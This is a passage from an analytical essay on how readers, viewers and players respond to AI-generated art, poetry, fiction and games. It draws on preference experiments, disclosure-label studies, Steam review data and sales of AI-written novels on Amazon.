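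The contest also favored the fine-tuned model, which had trained on the author's complete works, while the writers had 20 samples and their memory of the author's work. The writers were imitating someone else, which most novelists don't do professionally, and 450 words is too short to reveal a weak plot. General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better, so their 57% shows only a slight preference. It is close to the result of a New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages in a blind comparison.

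Similar results for other arts are a few years old. *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (van Hees et al., 2023) found that people shown pairs of artworks preferred pictures by the image generator DALL·E 2 to human ones. A separate group picked out the AI picture more often than chance, so people can prefer AI pictures even when the difference is visible.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known experiment on poetry. They used five poems by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the styles of other poets. According to a reanalysis in *Beauty Is Human*, 230 people who did not know who wrote the poems rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems 4.18. They also thought a person had written 61% of the AI poems but only 55% of the human ones. Chaucer is hard for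 modern readers, so the ratings may reflect how easy the poems were to read as much as how good they were.

### People credit a human for the work they love

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Twenty-four were well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations. The other 26 came from people who make AI art, and the organiser had screened out pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands. More than 11,000 people took the test, and their median score was 60%. Guessing would give about 50%.

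*Beauty Is Human*, published in October 2026, analyses the answers of 9,152 people who judged who had made a picture and later named that picture as their favourite. Of these people, 76.6% believed that a person had made their favourite, while other people judging the same pictures believed this 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human". It was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4), and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

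The gap was just as large among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognition does not explain it. A taste for a particular style explains little of it. Someone who loves old paintings might call all of them human, so the researchers also compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human. The gap was still 19 to 20 points. The gap was as large among people who said they had looked for errors, such as bad hands, as among people who said they had treated good or creative art as human.

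In this test, liking a picture was a poor guide to who made it. AI had made 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than its share of the other pictures, and six of the ten most popular. The most popular was an AI picture called *Riverside Cafe*, and 88% of its fans thought a person had made it. How a picture looked still affected what its fans believed. A person made *Giant Ship*, but only 38% of its fans thought so, compared with 16% of everyone else.

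Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Of those in the low-opinion group who did so, 80% believed that a person had made the picture. They scored higher on the test, on average, than AI art's greatest admirers. But the AI pictures they chose tended to be ones that other people also took for human work, and they were slightly more likely than the admirers to call the same picture human.

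The study cannot show whether people like a picture more because they think a person made it, as the label experiments would suggest, or take their enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. In the art test, participants named a favourite only after judging every picture, so they may have chosen among those they had already decided were made by people.

The reanalysis of the poetry experiment helps here because people rated each poem before saying who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem for quality, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a person had written it. But they knew the study was about authorship and may have been guessing the author while they rated.

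A few people cited a picture's artistic qualities as a reason for thinking it human, writing for instance that it "seems to have artistic vision". Remarks about beauty, emotion or creativity appeared in only 1.7% of the written explanations for the pictures, but 80% of those accompanied a verdict of "human". To find out whether liking a picture leads people to think it human or the other way round, researchers would have to change people's enjoyment without changing the picture. *Beauty Is Human* suggests reminding some viewers of an irrelevant reason for their good mood. If they had been using pleasure as evidence, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking it human.

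Whichever way the link runs, an exposure is likely to surprise a work's admirers most, because they were the most confident that a person made it. They could feel more cheated than other readers, or they could reject the accusation, as many of H.M. Wolfe's fans did. The link also works against human authors whose books disappoint. If people treat good work as human, they will tend to treat dull work as artificial. The Amazon reviewers in Dibia's study who suspected AI did complain about shallow writing more than other critics.

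### Whether quality softens the reaction

None of this tests whether people forgive AI use in a work they admire. A proper test would give people good and mediocre works, randomly label each as human-made or AI-made, and check whether the AI label lowered opinions of the good works less than opinions of the mediocre ones. Hardly anyone has done this with works chosen to differ clearly in quality.

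Porter and Machery's experiment comes fairly close, because they also told some participants that named poets had written the poems and told others that an AI program had. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.81 points relative to the poets' names. Without labels, people rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human ones. If the two effects simply add up, correctly labelled AI poems would still beat correctly labelled human ones by about 0.3 points. Readers would then prefer the AI poems without forgiving the use of AI, because the label would still lower their ratings.

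In Raj and colleagues' research, prizewinning stories also received lower ratings when they carried an AI label. The drop was a little smaller than in two of their experiments with ChatGPT's stories, which might mean that better work is penalized slightly less. But the stories and participants differed, and the prizewinning stories got lower average ratings than ChatGPT's stories had from other readers. The qualities a jury rewards may not be the ones that would soften an ordinary reader's reaction to an AI label.

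The art test shows that many people can like a picture they believe is AI-made. About 1,600 respondents chose an AI picture as their favourite after correctly identifying it as AI. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 12% named a favourite that they thought was AI-made. However, people can name a favourite without spending money or thinking that it deserves a prize.

Since January 2024, Steam, an online shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose generative AI on a game's page. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) collected 508,192 customer reviews from Steam. They compared games that disclosed AI with games that use procedural generation, an older technique for creating levels or worlds that players accept. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the others 86.3% of the time. Much of the difference came from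 free games. Among paid games, the figures were 78.9% and 86.9%.

These were different games, so poor quality could account for the whole gap. But when Bazzaz and Cooper's team read 600 reviews that mentioned AI, they found that some players had enjoyed a game and voted against it anyway. One called a game "so close to being a perfect 100/100" but refused to recommend it because some of the scenery was AI art. Another found a free game "reasonably fun" but gave it a thumbs down so that studios would not start to see AI art as normal. Many who objected on principle said they preferred rougher human art to polished AI art.

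Other reviewers complained about extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody seemed to have checked. Better work would satisfy these reviewers, but not the player who had already scored the game at nearly 100. Bazzaz and Cooper cannot say how common each attitude is, because they deliberately chose mostly negative reviews. They also found the two attitudes hard to tell apart when a reviewer wrote only "AI slop".

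Some of the vocabulary is not specific to AI. In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) counted words such as "soulless", "lazy" and "AI-generated" in negative reviews. At least one of these words appeared in 24% of negative reviews of games with an AI label and 14% of negative reviews of games without one. On their main measure, the gap was within the margin of error, and they did not adjust for the quality of the games.

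One analysis suggests that disclosing AI use severely hurts promising games but makes no difference to low-quality ones. A data analyst studied nearly 10,000 games released on Steam between January and October 2025, using the number of reviews as a rough substitute for sales. Games that disclosed AI averaged four reviews in their first month and the rest averaged seven, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* reports that the gap was about 53% after the analyst adjusted for publisher, developer experience and type of game.

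This penalty is the opposite of forgiveness, but part of it has another possible explanation. Some of these games might have drawn few reviews anyway, because studios that save money on art may also spend less on marketing, which the adjustments might not capture. The analyst calculated that a hidden factor could explain the penalty only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and separately cut reviews by 22%, though a very small budget might do both.

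Acclaim did not exempt the French role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* from an awards rule on generative AI. In December 2025 it won Game of the Year at The Game Awards, the industry's best-known prize. The same month, the smaller Indie Game Awards withdrew its two prizes for the game, while The Game Awards let its prize stand. The studio had said when entering the Indie Game Awards that it had used no generative AI, but the game had been released with some AI-generated placeholder textures, which the studio had since replaced. The Indie Game Awards organisers were enforcing an eligibility rule and did not claim that the textures made the game worse.

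### Ratings and money

People may also say they think less of AI work but buy it anyway. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans and a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were led to believe Brown had written it, and the rest knew it was by ChatGPT. The story stopped at its midpoint, and participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or do a few minutes of typing to read the ending.

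Participants who knew of ChatGPT's involvement rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest falls for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, and both groups were willing to do almost the same amount of typing. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no clear difference to their offers.

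Opinions of the story had only a modest effect on offers in general, which makes the result less surprising. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. On that basis, the lower ratings should have reduced offers by about 1.3 cents, probably too little for the study to detect. The participants had also already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended. Someone browsing in a bookshop has no such reason to put up with AI and can pick up another book.

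Kickstarter's backers faced a choice more like that of someone browsing, and AI projects there lost ground to others once the site required disclosure. But labelled work can earn a lot in total. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an estimate that Steam games disclosing AI had grossed $660 million by late 2025. The estimate doesn't show how much more they might have earned without the label.

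### Self-published novels on Amazon

Most buyers of AI-written fiction on Amazon see no AI label. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the 14,419 self-published novels that Krass describes, none of which included a disclosure about whether it contained AI text. They excluded titles with almost no sales activity, drew the books at random from the remaining new genre fiction, and matched them to daily sales records from a large publisher.

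They obtained the full text of every book, ran it through Pangram chapter by chapter, and calculated the share of segments that the detector did not label as human-written. They classed a book as having "substantial" AI text if that share was above 25%, and "light" AI text if it was lower but above zero. A single wrong flag puts a human-written novel in the light group, so that group probably includes some books written without AI.

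These are the shares of sales and revenue up to 90 days after publication, including advance orders:

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as the average book with none. The pattern was similar at any threshold for "substantial" between 10% and 50%. The gap was wider among the most successful books. Of the top 5%, only one in ten had substantial AI text.

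But these books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in spring 2026. By then they also made up 31% of new arrivals among the top 25 sellers the researchers tracked in each genre. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. The byline with the highest revenue brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's cut.

Revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in most genres, even for novels with no detected AI text. Among those novels, only fantasy and horror earned more, by 35%, and AI text appeared latest there. This pattern fits the complaint that AI books crowd out other authors, a problem that better AI writing would make worse. It does not prove that AI books took the revenue, because genres differ in many other ways.

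### What undisclosed sales can show

Coral Hart has produced 370 AI-written novels and depends on volume. The 200 or so published in a single year sold roughly 50,000 copies, according to New York Times figures cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. That is about 250 copies per book, which would disappoint most novelists who had spent a year on one. Hart's many pen names also limit the damage from exposure, since readers who abandon one may keep buying books under another.

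Hart's sales show that some people will buy AI-written romance when nobody tells them what it is, but not whether they would mind if they knew. People also buy a book before reading it, so sales reflect the cover, price and blurb at least as much as the prose. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of whether readers enjoyed a book, but they still wouldn't show whether those readers would have accepted the AI. The Amazon figures are also hard to interpret because they don't separate purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets people try a book at no extra cost.

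Weak sales are just as ambiguous. Buyers who did not know about the AI cannot have been boycotting it. The books may have been worse or had less advertising. Some buyers may have guessed that AI was involved, though. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which ran 1,000-word previews through a detector and found that the flagged books had lower ratings and weaker sales. Those ratings could reflect dull writing, suspicion of AI, or dull writing that made readers suspect AI.

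Commercial success does not show that the books were original, either. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. One example, from a book with substantial AI text, was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text and 37.7% in the top 50 with none, compared with 19.1% in fiction honoured by major literary prizes. The overlap does not prove copying, but buyers in this market evidently don't insist on original phrasing.

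Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that not disclosing AI use helps these books sell, but say they lack the data to test it. Amazon, which already requires authors to report AI-generated content to it, could test this by showing an AI notice to a random half of the shoppers who view a book.

### Sales before and after an exposure

The most direct evidence of how real readers react would be a book's sales before and after someone revealed the AI use. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for novels, and the famous cases are badly suited to it. Hachette stopped selling *Shy Girl*, so its later sales reflect the publisher's decision rather than readers' choices. Thélyson Orélien's novel was winning prizes and selling well before the accusation, but the publicity that followed could have attracted curious buyers while putting others off.

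Sales of most new books fall after the first few weeks. Suppose a novel sells 1,000 copies in the week before an exposure and 600 in a week a month later. If similar novels of the same age fell from 1,000 to 750 over the same period, the exposure would account for a loss of about 150 copies, and ordinary decline for the other 250. With daily sales records like those Chakrabarty and colleagues used, researchers could make this comparison for dozens of exposed books, including ones that no newspaper wrote about.

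Ratings are easier to see, but they can fail to show that people have changed their minds. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* kept its good average rating on Amazon even though half of the critical reviews of the book that Dibia collected blamed AI. Readers who enjoyed a book before its use of AI was exposed seldom return to change their rating. But some Steam players turned against games they had liked after learning about the AI, and a few promised to change their reviews if the developer removed it.
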